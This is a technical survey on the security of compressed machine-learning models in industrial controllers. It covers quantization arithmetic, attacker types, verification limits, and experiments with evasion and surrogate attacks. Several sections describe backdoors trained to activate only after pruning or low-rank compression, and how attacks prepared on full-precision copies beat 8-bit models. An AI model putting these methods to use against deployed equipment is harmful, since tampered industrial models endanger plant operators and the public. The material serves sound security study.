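# Security of compressed machine-learning models on industrial edge devices

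## Industrial controllers and how a model is compressed to fit them

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitor and control physical processes in factories, power stations, waterworks, railways and large buildings. Some of this equipment now runs machine-learning models, which are programs that learn their behaviour from example data instead of following rules an engineer wrote. Many of these models run "at the edge", on a device beside the machine rather than in a distant data centre. Such devices have little memory, so engineers compress the model before installing it. They store its numbers in fewer bits, remove parts that contribute little, and compile the rest for a particular chip. The result differs from the model that its developers trained and tested, and several people and tools have handled it along the way. A security assessment therefore has to consider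 both what an attacker can do to the compressed model and how much of the earlier testing still holds on the device.

The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the control loop as the basic unit of OT. A sensor measures a physical property, such as temperature. A controller compares the measurement with a target value, called the setpoint, and sends a command to an actuator, such as a valve or a motor, to keep the property near that value. Because these commands move real equipment, operators usually put safety first, then the integrity and availability of the system, and then the secrecy of its data.

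### A pump and its controller

A waterworks might monitor a pump with an accelerometer on the bearing housing that takes 4,096 vibration readings a second. A microcontroller, a small chip that contains both a processor and memory, collects the readings for a quarter of a second and computes how strongly the housing shakes at each frequency. A neural network with 250,000 weights (the numbers that training adjusts) classifies the result as healthy, worn or failing. The microcontroller then sends the class, as a single byte, to a programmable logic controller.

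A programmable logic controller (PLC) is an industrial computer that reads sensors, runs a control program and sets outputs in a fixed repeating cycle. Above it are the operators' screens and the engineers' workstations, and below it the motors, valves, pumps and relays, in the arrangement that *PLC-BinX* (2026), a paper on analysing compiled PLC programs, sets out. Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026), in *ESBMC-PLC+*, a paper on proving PLC programs correct, divide the cycle into four steps:

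1. The PLC copies the state of all its inputs into a block of memory, the process image. This snapshot stays frozen for the rest of the cycle.
2. It runs the control program from beginning to end, reading from the snapshot and writing results to a second block.
3. It copies the second block to the output modules, which drive the actuators.
4. It handles network traffic and diagnostics, and resets a watchdog timer.

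One cycle typically takes between 1 and 100 milliseconds. If a cycle runs too long, the watchdog puts the PLC into a fault mode, according to *SoK* (2024), a survey of PLC security. With a cycle of 10 milliseconds, the PLC in the pump example reads the same class about 25 times before a new one arrives. It handles the byte like the signal from a limit switch. In the simplest design, "worn" only raises a maintenance alarm.

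The control program changes little once it is in service. According to *From AI-assisted to AI-native Industrial Control* (2026), engineers choose the hardware, wire it, write the logic in the vendor's own tool, load it, and tune its timers and control loops, after which the PLC carries out a largely fixed task. Engineers can read such a program line by line, which nobody can do with the model's 250,000 weights. Sometimes they can also prove things about the program. The method of Dantas and colleagues lets the inputs take any value and checks that a safety property holds in every future cycle. For the pump, such a proof could establish a limit on what the PLC does, whatever byte the microcontroller sends, although the method was evaluated on 18 benchmark programs and not on whole plants.

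### What the models do

*Downsides of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry* (Chigullapally, Vittala and colleagues, 2026) collects cases of the main industrial uses. For visual inspection, a maker of disposable gas lighters used cameras over the production line and a neural network to find cracks and misaligned parts. For predictive maintenance, another network learned from three years of readings on an industrial press (current, oil level, pressure, motor speed, temperature) and predicted failures up to a month ahead. A third network, which detects faults in rotating machines, is the closest to the pump example. It reached 99.98% accuracy on one public collection of recordings and 98% on another. Both collections come from laboratory rigs, so the scores don't show how accurate the network would be in a wet pump house with worn mountings and a neighbouring machine that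 shakes the floor.

Anomaly detection needs fewer examples of damage. The model learns what normal operation looks like and flags departures from it, without naming the fault. Setpoint advice comes closer to control. A model might propose a pump speed that moves the same water with less electricity, and an operator accepts or rejects it. Some makers also support models that work inside a control loop. Beckhoff, a German maker of industrial PCs, recommends its fastest products for this in *TwinCAT 3 Machine Learning* and gives the smoothing of a motor's uneven torque as an example.

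### Three classes of device

Microcontrollers have the least room for a model. Their working memory, which holds intermediate values while the model runs, is usually 32 to 512 kB, according to *From Tiny Machine Learning to Tiny Deep Learning* (Somvanshi, Islam and colleagues, 2025). Flash memory, which keeps the program and the weights when the power is off, is often under 1 MB. Many of these chips have no circuitry for floating-point arithmetic. The three development boards listed in *TinyML Security* (Huckelberry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) have relatively large memories, with 340 kB to 1 MB of working memory and 1 to 2 MB of flash. Their clocks run at 120 to 216 MHz. *David and Goliath* (Costa and Pinto, 2024) points out that microcontrollers also lack the memory-management unit that an ordinary operating system uses to keep programs apart, which makes them less secure.

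Embedded graphics processors, such as Nvidia's Jetson family, are larger edge devices with gigabytes of memory and gigahertz clocks. Engineers often compress models for these devices more to increase speed than to save space. Costa and Pinto warn that the rules for storing a model in fewer bits differ so much between graphics processors and microcontrollers that the resulting networks have different structures and parameters. An experiment on one class of device is therefore weak evidence about the other.

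The third class is an accelerator module that plugs in beside the PLC. Siemens' *Technology Module TM NPU* (2023) is the equipment manual for one such module, which is built around an Intel vision processor and meant mainly for quality checks by camera. The PLC triggers the module through the process image. The module then fetches a picture, resizes it, runs the network and returns the result. The process image has 256 bytes in each direction, two of them reserved, so the result sent to the control program can take up at most 254 bytes. The module loads its script, settings and network from a 2 GB memory card. Adoption seems to have been cautious at first. Siemens announced the module in *Artificial Intelligence for Simatic* (2018), and a note from Siemens (2021) still made its purchase subject to conditions.

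Beckhoff puts the model on the controller itself, an industrial PC running PLC software. Its two inference engines, TF3800 for classic algorithms and TF3810 for neural networks, run on the PC's main processor in hard real time, meaning with a guaranteed deadline. In the program Beckhoff documents, one call loads a model and another executes it in the control cycle. Beckhoff's *TwinCAT 3* put the response time of small networks below 100 microseconds in 2019. Larger models go to a third product, TF3820, which runs in a separate process and can use a graphics processor. Beckhoff's *TwinCAT Machine Learning offers further inference engine* describes it as "near-real-time". A model inside the cycle endangers the control program if it finishes late, whereas one outside it may return a result that is already out of date. The trade press was still advertising the product family in spring 2025, in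 *New software addition enables machine learning integration*.

An ordinary PLC has room for small neural networks at most. One controller has 1.5 MB for programs and 5 MB for data, according to Siemens' *SIMATIC S7-1500F integrated*.

### From training to flash memory

The full-precision model is the model as trained, with its weights stored as 32-bit floating-point numbers. The deployed model is the compressed and compiled version that runs on the device. Conversion is the series of steps that turns the full-precision model into the deployed model.

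Costa and Pinto note that the smallest devices only run models, which developers train in cloud-like environments. For the pump, data scientists would gather recordings of healthy and damaged bearings, label them and adjust the weights until the network's classes match the labels. Recordings of failing bearings are scarce because a well-run plant replaces a bearing before it fails. The team may therefore bring in another party by using public data, starting from a network that somebody else trained, or generating artificial samples, as Chigullapally and colleagues describe for inspection systems with few defective parts to learn from.

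Pruning removes weights, or whole units, that contribute little to accuracy. Setting scattered weights to zero saves no space unless the storage format can skip the zeros, so developers for small chips often prefer to remove whole units. If a layer of 64 units with 100 inputs each feeds a layer of 32 units, removing 16 of the 64 saves 1,600 weights in the first layer and the 512 weights that connected those units to the second. Distillation instead trains a small network, the student, to reproduce the probabilities that a large network, the teacher, outputs for the training data.

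Quantization stores a model's weights and intermediate values in fewer bits, commonly as 8-bit integers. The weights are known, but the intermediate values depend on the input, so developers run a set of typical inputs, called calibration data, through the network and record the range of values at each layer. Quantizing a model after training is called post-training quantization, and Costa and Pinto used it for all their models. Quantization-aware training instead simulates the rounding during training so that the weights can adapt to it.

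The compiler rewrites the network for one chip by merging operations, replacing those the chip lacks and planning memory use. Microcontrollers often run models with TensorFlow Lite Micro, an open-source program, on top of a library of fast routines from the chip designer Arm. Controller makers have their own toolchains. Beckhoff's *Open Neural Network Exchange (ONNX)* explains that the company imports trained models through an open file format that many training programs can write. Siemens relies on Intel's OpenVINO toolkit and tells users to pick the version that matches the module so that the network converts correctly. Because the deployed model depends partly on the tool's version, an engineer who repeats a conversion two years later with newer tools may not get the same model.

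Finally, someone writes the compressed model and the rest of the device's firmware (its permanent software) to flash memory through a programming port, a memory card or a network update.

| Step | Who controls it |
|---|---|
| Training | The developers, and whoever supplied outside data or a ready-trained network |
| Pruning and distillation | The developers, and the publishers of the software libraries they use |
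| Quantization | Whoever runs the converter and picks the calibration data; the converter's makers, who set the rounding rules |
| Compilation | The makers of the compiler and of the chip's routines |
| Writing to flash | The device maker or integrator at first; later the maintenance staff, or whoever can issue an update |

A waterworks that buys a finished vibration sensor does not control the first four steps and may not control the fifth. It may not know which tools the supplier used. The workflow that Somvanshi and colleagues describe ends with an evaluation on the target device. That is the right place for it because conversion changes the model, so accuracy measured only before conversion may not match the accuracy of the deployed model.

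### Quantization in numbers

The usual formula for quantization is

q = round(r/S) + Z

The converter replaces each original number r with an integer q. The scale S is the distance between the values that neighbouring integers represent, and the zero point Z is the integer that represents zero. An 8-bit q runs from −128 to 127, and the converter sets any value outside that range to the nearest limit. The device converts a stored integer back by computing S × (q − Z).

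Suppose the largest weight in a layer is 1, so the converter can set S = 1/127 and Z = 0. A weight of 0.30 gives 0.30 × 127 = 38.1, which rounds to 38. Converting 38 back gives 38/127 = 0.2992, an error of 0.0008. Every weight between about 0.295 and 0.303 also becomes 38, and every weight smaller than about 0.0039 becomes zero. Because rounding discards these differences, nobody can recover the full-precision weights from the deployed ones.

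One large weight makes rounding coarser for all the weights that share its scale. If one weight in the same layer were 10 instead of 1, the scale would be 10/127. The weight of 0.30 would then be stored as 4 and read back as 0.315, an error nineteen times as large.

The zero point is useful for values that lie to one side of zero. If the calibration data produce intermediate values between 0 and 6, setting S = 6/255 and Z = −128 uses the whole integer range, with 0 becoming −128 and 6 becoming 127. A value of 9, outside the calibrated range, also becomes 127 and reads back as 6. This could be serious for the pump. If the developers calibrated only on healthy bearings, the strong vibration of a failing one might produce values above 6, and the deployed model would lose differences that the full-precision model had learned to use. Good average accuracy over mostly healthy recordings would not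 reveal the problem.

Engineers accept all this because it saves memory. The pump model's 250,000 weights take 1 MB at 32 bits (four bytes) each and 250 kB at 8 bits. A microcontroller with 512 kB of flash cannot hold the 32-bit weights, while the 8-bit weights leave about half of the space for the firmware. At 16 bits, the weights would take 500 kB, leaving almost no room for the program that runs the model. Integer arithmetic also suits chips without floating-point circuits.

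### Three attackers

Huckelberry and colleagues counted about 347 publications from 2015 to 2023 on models, software and hardware for machine learning on microcontrollers, and nine on its security. Their threat model assumes an attacker with physical or remote access to the device. For industrial devices, it helps to treat the supply chain separately because many parties handle the model before it reaches the plant.

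**The network attacker** has a foothold on the plant's network, perhaps through a stolen maintenance account or an infected office computer. NIST notes that OT once ran on specialized equipment in isolation, which ordinary operating systems and network protocols have since eroded. Wireless links also expose the network to people near the site but outside it. How far the attacker gets depends on how the plant divides its network into layers (many follow the Purdue model). At the pump, this attacker could read or forge the byte sent to the PLC, and could replace the model if the device accepts updates over the network without checking where they come from. The attacker cannot access the vibration readings, because the accelerometer is wired straight to the microcontroller. An evasion attack, which changes an input so that the model gives a wrong output, is therefore of little use here, and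 forging the byte is easier. Evasion may be more useful in plants where sensor readings cross the network before they reach the model.

Encryption would help against forgery, but it has to share the same few hundred kilobytes of memory with the model. Compact versions of TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic, exist for the larger microcontrollers, so Huckelberry and colleagues overgeneralize when they say that chips of this size cannot run it.

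**The supply-chain attacker** acts before the device reaches the plant, or later through an update. This attacker may have access to training data, pre-trained networks, calibration data, conversion tools or firmware, but rarely to all of them. They can plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour activated by a particular signal called the trigger. One tampered model can end up in every pump that the supplier equips. The attacker cannot watch the plant, so the trigger has to be something that will happen there anyway or that an accomplice can bring about.

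Huckelberry and colleagues rate the severity of attacks on a standard ten-point scale. They give 7.5 to both tampering with model updates and intercepting and altering messages, but only 4.2 to backdoors. The scores are their judgement about an idealized device, and the backdoor score assumes that the attacker has physical access. A backdoor that arrives through a supplier doesn't require physical access, so 4.2 is probably too low in that case.

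**The physical attacker** can reach the sensor, the wiring and the chip, and may be a contractor, an employee or an intruder at an unstaffed pumping station. This attacker can alter the vibration that the sensor picks up, copy or overwrite the memory, or use fault injection, which physically disturbs a chip so that it computes or stores a wrong value. The attacker can also use side channels, which are information leaks through power use, electromagnetic emission or timing. Siemens advises users of its module to lock the housing over the memory card, block unused network sockets mechanically, keep backups of the neural networks and remove the card when the module goes out of service.

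An attacker standing next to a pump has simpler ways to stop it than attacking a neural network, so the model is a sensible target mainly when the attacker wants the damage to look like ordinary wear or wants the model itself. Identical devices run the same model, so an attacker who copies it from one device has the model used in all of them and can study it at leisure.

Attackers also differ in what they know about the model, and Costa and Pinto distinguish three levels. A white-box attacker has the whole model, including the scales and zero points. A gray-box attacker lacks those but can see the probability that the model assigns to each class. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the final class. A physical attacker who reads out the flash may reach the white-box level at once, and a dishonest supplier starts there. The network attacker at the pump can do less than a black-box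 attacker, because they can read the final class from the single byte but cannot choose the input. If the microcontroller sent all three class probabilities to help the maintenance staff, anyone listening on the network could read them too.

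## What theory says about a model before and after compression

In theory, a neural network computes with exact real numbers, but no device can do this. The same weights therefore define one function in real arithmetic, another in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic and a third in 8-bit integer arithmetic. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, treat these as different interpretations of one network and point out that a property that holds under one may fail under another.

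Even 32-bit arithmetic departs from the formula, and eight-bit integers depart from it much further. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, the function x/(|x| + 1), which some networks apply to their intermediate values. In exact arithmetic it never decreases as x grows, but in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to 0.9374999 at x = 15.000003.

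### How small rounding errors add up

In a simple example, one unit computes a weighted sum of 100 inputs, each equal to 1, and every weight is 0.4 of a rounding step (the scale S). Before rounding, the sum is 100 × 0.4 = 40 steps. Rounding turns every weight into 0, so the sum becomes 0. If a sum above 20 steps triggers an alarm for a failing bearing, the full-precision model raises the alarm and the deployed model does not, even though no weight moved by more than half a step.

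With n inputs between −1 and 1, rounding the weights can shift the sum by up to n/2 steps, or 50 steps for 100 inputs. Ordinary rounding errors differ in sign and mostly cancel. If they are independent and spread evenly across the step, the shift for 100 inputs has a standard deviation of about 3 steps, so a shift of 40 would practically never happen by accident. But someone who chooses the weights can make the errors add up instead of cancelling, and researchers have trained models that behave maliciously only after compression. The fact that honest suppliers' models have worked well after compression is therefore weak evidence that a dishonest supplier's model will.

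Rounding also maps many full-precision models, some harmless and some not, to the same deployed model. For example, a deployed unit with 100 zero weights could come from a full-precision unit whose weights summed to anything between −50 and 50 steps. A waterworks that reads out the chip therefore cannot tell which full-precision model the supplier tested, and the supplier's tests of that model do not establish how the chip behaves. But anyone with the full-precision model and the exact converter settings can compute the deployed model and test it.

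### Choosing enough bits

A lemma in *The Cost of Robustness* (2025) proves that a network with bounded weights and inputs has a finite-precision copy, with the same layout, whose output stays within any chosen error of the original for every input. The copy uses a number of bits per weight that grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers. An engineer with an 8-bit chip, however, has a fixed number of bits and an unknown error. The lemma also covers only the precision of the weights, whereas an integer device rounds the intermediate values too.

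Murthy, Das and Islam (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks to Parameter Quantization*, used automated solvers to work out how far rounding can move a network's confidence in a class, because testing is never exhaustive. *CEG4N* (2022) describes a method for choosing bit widths. An optimizer proposes the smallest widths at which the quantized network agrees with the original on a list of inputs. A verifier then looks for any other input on which the two disagree. If it finds one, that input joins the list and the search resumes. A successful search proves that both networks choose the same class for every input in the range checked, including any that the original misclassifies.

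### How far the weights have to move

In *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, Evans and Tanner (2026) ask how much a network's weights must change before its answer changes. They start from the margin, the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. The answer changes when the margin falls below zero.

Their exact result concerns a change in one layer. For a single input and a chosen set of new scores, the smallest change in that layer's weights has length

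‖ΔW‖ = ‖d‖ / ‖z‖

Here z is the list of values entering the layer, and d is how far the layer's output must move for the later layers to produce the new scores. The length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared values. In the toy case, z consists of 100 ones, so its length is 10. Lowering the sum from 40 to the threshold of 20 takes a weight change of length 20/10 = 2 steps, or 0.2 of a step per weight. Rounding moves every weight by 0.4 of a step in the same direction, which is a change of length 4, twice the length needed to flip the output.

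The formula assumes that the later layers are locally invertible, so the new scores can be traced back to an output of the changed layer. Pooling layers, which merge neighbouring values, break this assumption, and so can the ReLU function, which sets negative values to zero. The method can then still find a change that works, but perhaps not the smallest one. The minimum also applies only to the chosen scores, and other scores that rank the same wrong class first might need a smaller change.

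The second result covers any architecture and changes in all layers at once. A change of class requires

margin ≤ √2 × L × ‖Δθ‖

where ‖Δθ‖ is the length of the whole weight change and L, the Lipschitz constant, is the most that the scores can move per unit of weight change for the given input. If the right-hand side is smaller than the margin, the class cannot change. If it is larger, the class may or may not change.

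Low-rank compression, a method besides pruning and quantization, replaces a layer's table of weights with the product of two thinner tables. A layer of 64 units with 100 inputs has 6,400 weights, and a version of rank 10 needs only 10 × (64 + 100) = 1,640. The usual procedure splits the table into a sum of patterns and drops the weakest. Each pattern i has a strength σᵢ, an input direction vᵢ and an output direction uᵢ. For the final layer, Evans and Tanner show that the margin falls by

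s = Σ σᵢ (δ · uᵢ)(vᵢ · z)

summed over the dropped patterns, where δ is the direction that separates the correct class from the runner-up. The class changes if s exceeds the original margin. Suppose a dropped pattern has strength 0.5 and δ · u is 1. An ordinary input with v · z = 0.2 loses 0.1 of its margin, while an input with v · z = 8 loses 4. A supplier could train a network so that a trigger excites exactly the patterns that compression will discard.

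### Trying the bounds on trained networks

Evans and Tanner first checked the exact formula on a five-layer network that sorts points in a plane into four classes. They retrained one layer at a time to make the network misclassify a point, while penalizing large changes. Every change that caused a misclassification was larger than the computed minimum. The closest was in the fourth layer, where the change was 0.110 and the minimum was 0.104. This confirms the formula on a network that satisfies its assumptions, which most practical networks do not.

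The pruning experiment used ResNet18, an image classifier, trained so that a backdoor would appear once the model was pruned. The experiment followed a single image with a margin of 2.55. With 10% of the weights set to zero, the right-hand side of the second formula was 1.61, so the predicted class could not change. At 11% it exceeded the margin, but the class did not change until 17%, when the right-hand side had reached 72.87, nearly 29 times the margin.

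The 10% threshold is less certain than Evans and Tanner's word "provable" suggests. They estimated L from the network's behaviour at its original weights, but a strict proof needs a value that holds all the way from those weights to the pruned ones. The threshold also applies to only one image in one trained network. Across five training runs of the same kind, pruning 10% of the weights gave an average attack success rate (the share of attacked inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants) of 41%, with a standard deviation of 49 points, so the backdoor evidently activated almost fully in some runs and hardly at all in others.

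The bound helps even less with 8-bit rounding. Rounding n weights that share a step S moves the weight vector by at most S√n/2, which is about 2 for the pump model's 250,000 weights and a step of 1/127. To rule out a flip at a margin of 2.55, L would have to be below about 0.9, whereas the estimate for ResNet18 was about 563. The pump's network is smaller and its L is unknown, but a certificate of this kind seems unlikely unless the developers train the network to have a low L. Even then, the certificate would not cover the rounding of intermediate values.

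The low-rank attack worked well on VGG16, another image classifier. Cutting the final layer from rank 10 to rank 8 raised the attack success rate from 10.1%, about what chance gives with ten classes, to 96.2%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 85.9% to 85.1%. The attacker had an advantage, since the training had used the same ranks that Evans and Tanner later applied. They also estimated how far they could reduce the rank of layers in Phi-2, a language model far larger than anything that runs on a microcontroller, without changing its answers on the samples they considered. These layers have a full rank of 2,560. A simplified version of the exact formula put the limit near rank 1,900, and the more cautious bound put it near 2,100. They describe the first estimate as a tool for sensitivity analysis, not a formal certificate.

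### Proofs about the integers themselves

Formal verification tries to prove a statement about every input in a range, for example that changing each pixel by one grey level never changes the class. Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2020), in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, translated a quantized network's integer arithmetic, including the truncation after each layer, into a logical formula. A solver then searches for an input that breaks the property. If it rules out every such input, the property holds for the integer arithmetic that the formula describes.

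Giacobbe and colleagues found that a network's robustness need not consistently rise or fall as the number of bits increases, because of how rounding works. For example, 5/16 rounds to 1/2 with one fractional bit, 1/4 with two and 3/8 with three, so only the two-bit version falls below a threshold of 0.3. They built a network of seven units that resists every permitted attack on one input at one and three fractional bits but not at two. On another input, it resists every permitted attack at two fractional bits but not at one or three. A proof about a 16-bit version of a model therefore guarantees nothing about the 8-bit version.

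To see how often this matters, they trained an 890-neuron classifier for handwritten digits and allowed attacks that changed each pixel by one or two grey levels. They compared proofs about the exact-arithmetic network with proofs about its quantized versions. All methods finished on 244 images.

| Bits | Robust in exact arithmetic, attackable when quantized | Attackable in exact arithmetic, robust when quantized | Accuracy without attack | Median solver time per check |
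|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 25.0% | 3.3% | 73.4% | 18 min |
| 7 | 6.6% | 1.6% | 91.8% | 1 h 29 min |
| 8 | 2.9% | 0.4% | 92.2% | 3 h 41 min |
| 9 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 94.3% | 5 h 34 min |
| 10 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 95.5% | 8 h 58 min |

The 25% in the first row overstates what an attacker gains, because most of the failed proofs reflect lost accuracy. With no attack, the 6-bit network got 26.6% of these images wrong, compared with 5.3% for the floating-point network. The misleading "robust" verdicts affect seven images at 8 bits and one at 9 and 10 bits. For 8-bit devices, the experiment therefore shows a real but small gap, on an easy task. Some images were safe at 7 bits but attackable at 9 and 10, so the unsteadiness also occurs outside contrived networks.

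In a second experiment, Giacobbe and colleagues trained a network to predict students' mathematics scores and quantized it to between 6 and 10 bits. The largest difference the network could produce between two students who differed only in gender grew from 15 points at 10 bits to 22 at 6. An ordinary accuracy test would have missed this change because the average error stayed between 4.1% and 4.6%.

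### Is quantized verification harder?

Verifying a neural network is NP-complete when the arithmetic is exact and the property is written as linear inequalities. A computer can check a proposed counterexample quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. Henzinger and colleagues proved that verifying quantized networks is PSPACE-hard, and therefore probably harder still, when the property is written in a language of bit-by-bit operations. They attributed the extra difficulty to the quantized networks.

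Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, dispute that interpretation and attribute the higher complexity to the richer language instead. Their own results suggest that precision also matters, because verification remains NP-complete even in the bit-by-bit language when the precision is fixed. The earlier proof uses numbers whose length grows exponentially with the size of the logical puzzle they encode, and no microcontroller supports such numbers. Theory therefore gives no reason to think that verification for an 8-bit device belongs to a harder complexity class than it did before compression.

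Verifying a quantized network can still be slower in practice than verifying the original. The fastest verification tools for exact arithmetic rely on ReLU networks being piecewise linear. Rounding breaks each linear piece into many small steps, which those tools handle poorly.

### What verifiers can handle

Henzinger and colleagues simplified the formulas given to the solver, which cut the median time on the digit task by a factor of more than 500 compared with the best earlier configuration. On a 6-bit network with 52,650 parameters, their tool settled every image checked at an attack radius of 1, but only 55.7% at a radius of 4. For pictures of clothing, the share at radius 4 was 40.9%. The pump's network has nearly five times as many weights. One way around the problem is to train networks so that proofs about them are easier. *Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training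 Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks* (2022) does this by accounting for rounding during training.

Manino and colleagues report that verifiers that assume exact arithmetic can now handle more than a million neurons for some properties. Tools that check the program itself can handle much less. The same researchers tested eight leading software verifiers on 912 neural-network programs written in C, the largest with 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% of the programs and a wrong one on 3%. They could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. The programs use floating-point numbers, so even the order of additions affects the result. Integer code avoids this problem as long as no sum overflows, so these scores do not apply directly to an 8-bit device.

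*Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (2025) covers attacks that change stored bits after installation, where a single flipped bit can matter. For the pump, a proof about the control program is still easier to obtain because it does not depend on the network.

### Costs, toolchains and physical processes

The size of a change to a model's weights doesn't measure the attacker's effort. A supplier can rewrite every weight during training with almost no extra effort, while an intruder at the pumping station may need hours and special equipment to alter one. Under the theorems, the supplier's change counts as harder because it is larger.

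They also assume the arithmetic is known. Giacobbe and colleagues specify truncation towards zero and enough spare bits to prevent overflow, but a vendor's converter may merge layers, and the chip's routines may round differently. Manino and colleagues note that exchange formats such as ONNX, which Beckhoff uses to import models, contain too little implementation detail for verification at this level. A proof about the deployed model therefore requires information that the plant, and perhaps the supplier, does not have.

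Finally, a proof needs an exact description of the permitted inputs. It is easy to specify a change of one grey level per pixel, but hard to specify what a person can do to a bearing housing with a hammer or a loosened bolt, or how an ageing sensor drifts. The pump's network also outputs four classes a second, or 14,400 an hour. Whether one wrong class matters depends on how the control program filters the classes and how fast the bearing is failing, and none of these theorems accounts for either.

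## Experiments with manipulated inputs

Compression stops some evasion attacks and barely affects others, depending largely on how the attacker works out which way to change the input. Attacking an 8-bit model directly often fails where the same attack would have beaten the full-precision model. However, an attack prepared on a full-precision copy often works against the 8-bit model.

### How an attack finds its direction

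Most evasion attacks use a gradient, which shows how the model's error changes when each input value rises slightly. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) raises or lowers every input value by the same small amount, whichever increases the error. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, recalculates the gradient after each one and keeps the total change to any value within a fixed limit. For images, researchers often set the limit at 8 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, because people hardly notice a change that small.

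A white-box attacker calculates the gradient from the weights. A gray-box attacker can estimate it from the class probabilities by setting one input value a small amount h above and then h below its original value, and dividing the difference in output by 2h. A black-box attacker can search for the boundary between two classes by trial and error, which takes thousands of queries per picture. The black-box attacker can also train a surrogate model on the target's outputs, calculate gradients on the surrogate and try the resulting inputs on the target. This is called transfer, and it works when the boundaries between classes are in similar places in both models, even if their weights are completely different.

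Rounding interferes with the estimate. Suppose an output rises with an input at a slope of 1, and the device rounds the output to multiples of 1/127, or about 0.0079. With h = 0.0001, the attacker's two measurements are taken at inputs 0.0002 apart. About 38 times in 39, both outputs round to the same value and the estimated slope is 0. Otherwise, they round to neighbouring values and the estimate is 0.0079/0.0002, or about 39. The estimates average about 1, but each one is far from the true slope. This effect is called gradient masking. It makes the weakness harder to find but doesn't remove it, because the rounded output still follows the original slope over larger changes in the input. An attacker can avoid the problem by using a larger h or a copy of the model that doesn't round.

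### Ten attacks on three small networks

Costa and Pinto tested three image networks small enough for microcontrollers. The first sorts pictures from CIFAR-10, a public collection of 32 × 32-pixel photographs, into ten classes. The second detects whether a person is in the picture, and the third distinguishes four diseases of coffee plants. Quantization to 8 bits lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on each task. Costa and Pinto tuned ten attacks to reduce the full-precision models' accuracy as much as possible, aiming for below chance, and then used the same settings on the 8-bit and 16-bit versions.

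The table gives the remaining accuracy on CIFAR-10. For the last column, the attacker prepared the images using the full-precision model and then fed them to the 8-bit model.

| Attack | What the attacker sees | Full precision, attacked directly | 8-bit, attacked directly | 8-bit, attack prepared on full precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 88.3% | 87.5% | – |
| ZOO | Class probabilities | 24.7% | 87.5% | 39.6% |
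| Square, limit per pixel | Class probabilities | 6.1% | 82.3% | 29.9% |
| Square, limit on total change | Class probabilities | 47.3% | 67.8% | 56.3% |
| Boundary | Final class | 7.7% | 6.5% | 69.7% |
| GeoDA | Final class | 11.0% | 13.0% | 66.2% |

ZOO, which estimates the gradient as described above, failed on the 8-bit model and left every picture unchanged. Yet the pictures it prepared on the full-precision model cut the 8-bit model's accuracy to 39.6%, so the 8-bit model was still vulnerable. The Square attack, which adds random coloured squares and keeps those that increase the error, shows the same pattern. Costa and Pinto also estimated gradients for the CIFAR-10 models and found that 88% of the entries were zero at 8 bits, compared with 70% at full precision.

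The Boundary attack starts from a badly distorted picture that the model already gets wrong and moves it back towards the original. It worked as well at 8 bits as at full precision, but the total change from the original (its length, as defined for weights above) rose from 0.19 to 1.38. Costa and Pinto conclude that inputs lie further from the boundary in an 8-bit model. They may be right, but the attack could also have stopped at a larger change than necessary because rounding hampered it. In their proofs, Giacobbe and colleagues found no consistent rise or fall in robustness with the number of bits. On the person detector, both black-box attacks failed at every precision, so those results don't show how rounding affects robustness.

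White-box attacks cannot use an exact gradient of the 8-bit model, because rounding makes it a step function, which is flat between jumps and has no slope at a jump. Costa and Pinto therefore generated the manipulated images on the full-precision model and tested them on the 8-bit model. DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, reduced the 8-bit CIFAR-10 model's accuracy to 78.4%. AutoAttack, which combines four attacks, reduced it to 9.8%, and one version of the Carlini-Wagner attack reduced it to 5.6%.

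Part of this spread comes from the picture format. On a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, DeepFool changed each value by about 0.001 on average, or roughly a quarter of a grey level. The original pictures consist of whole grey levels, so storing the attacked picture in 8 bits probably restores most pixels exactly. An ordinary 8-bit camera would remove the same change before the picture reached a full-precision model. The Carlini-Wagner attack changed values by about one grey level on average, and much of that change remained after rounding.

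DeepFool, Boundary and GeoDA are also designed to stop as soon as they cross the full-precision model's decision boundary. If the 8-bit model's boundary lies slightly further out, the images they produce do not cross it.

### Attacking through a surrogate

*Breaking TinyML* (Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that avoids gradient masking by never measuring a gradient on the device. The attacker has temporary physical access and feeds digital pictures into the connection between the camera and the chip. The attacker knows that the model uses 8-bit integers but sees only the final class, for example from a pin that switches when the model detects something.

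The researchers showed the target 50,000 images and recorded its answers, then fine-tuned large public image networks on those answers for ten epochs. On CIFAR-10, these surrogates agreed with the 8-bit target on about 83% to 84% of images. The best surrogate for person detection agreed on 82%. The researchers then ran FGSM and PGD on the surrogates, with the usual limit of 8/255, and tried 1,000 attacked test images on the target.

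PGD cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.3% to 38.0%, and FGSM cut it to 50.0%. Both attacks had a much smaller effect on person detection, where accuracy fell from 86.1% to 75.7% with PGD and to 73.4% with FGSM. Huckelberry and colleagues suggest that this is because a two-class model has only one boundary to cross, with no other classes nearby, and because its yes-or-no answers provide less information for training the surrogate. The surrogates were indeed right on only about 70% to 72% of the person-detection images, compared with 85.6% for the target.

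The 50,000 queries would take between 0.5 and 3.4 hours, depending on the microcontroller. The researchers calculated these times by measuring the average time per query over 1,000 queries and multiplying it by 50,000. On the fastest board, the camera is the bottleneck, since 50,000 pictures at 30 per second take 28 minutes. The corresponding estimates for the Square attack range from 9.3 to 135.6 hours.

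The number of queries a surrogate saves depends on how many pictures the attacker wants to alter. If a direct black-box attack needs 5,000 queries per picture, building the surrogate takes as many queries as attacking ten pictures directly, so it saves queries only if the attacker wants to alter more than ten.
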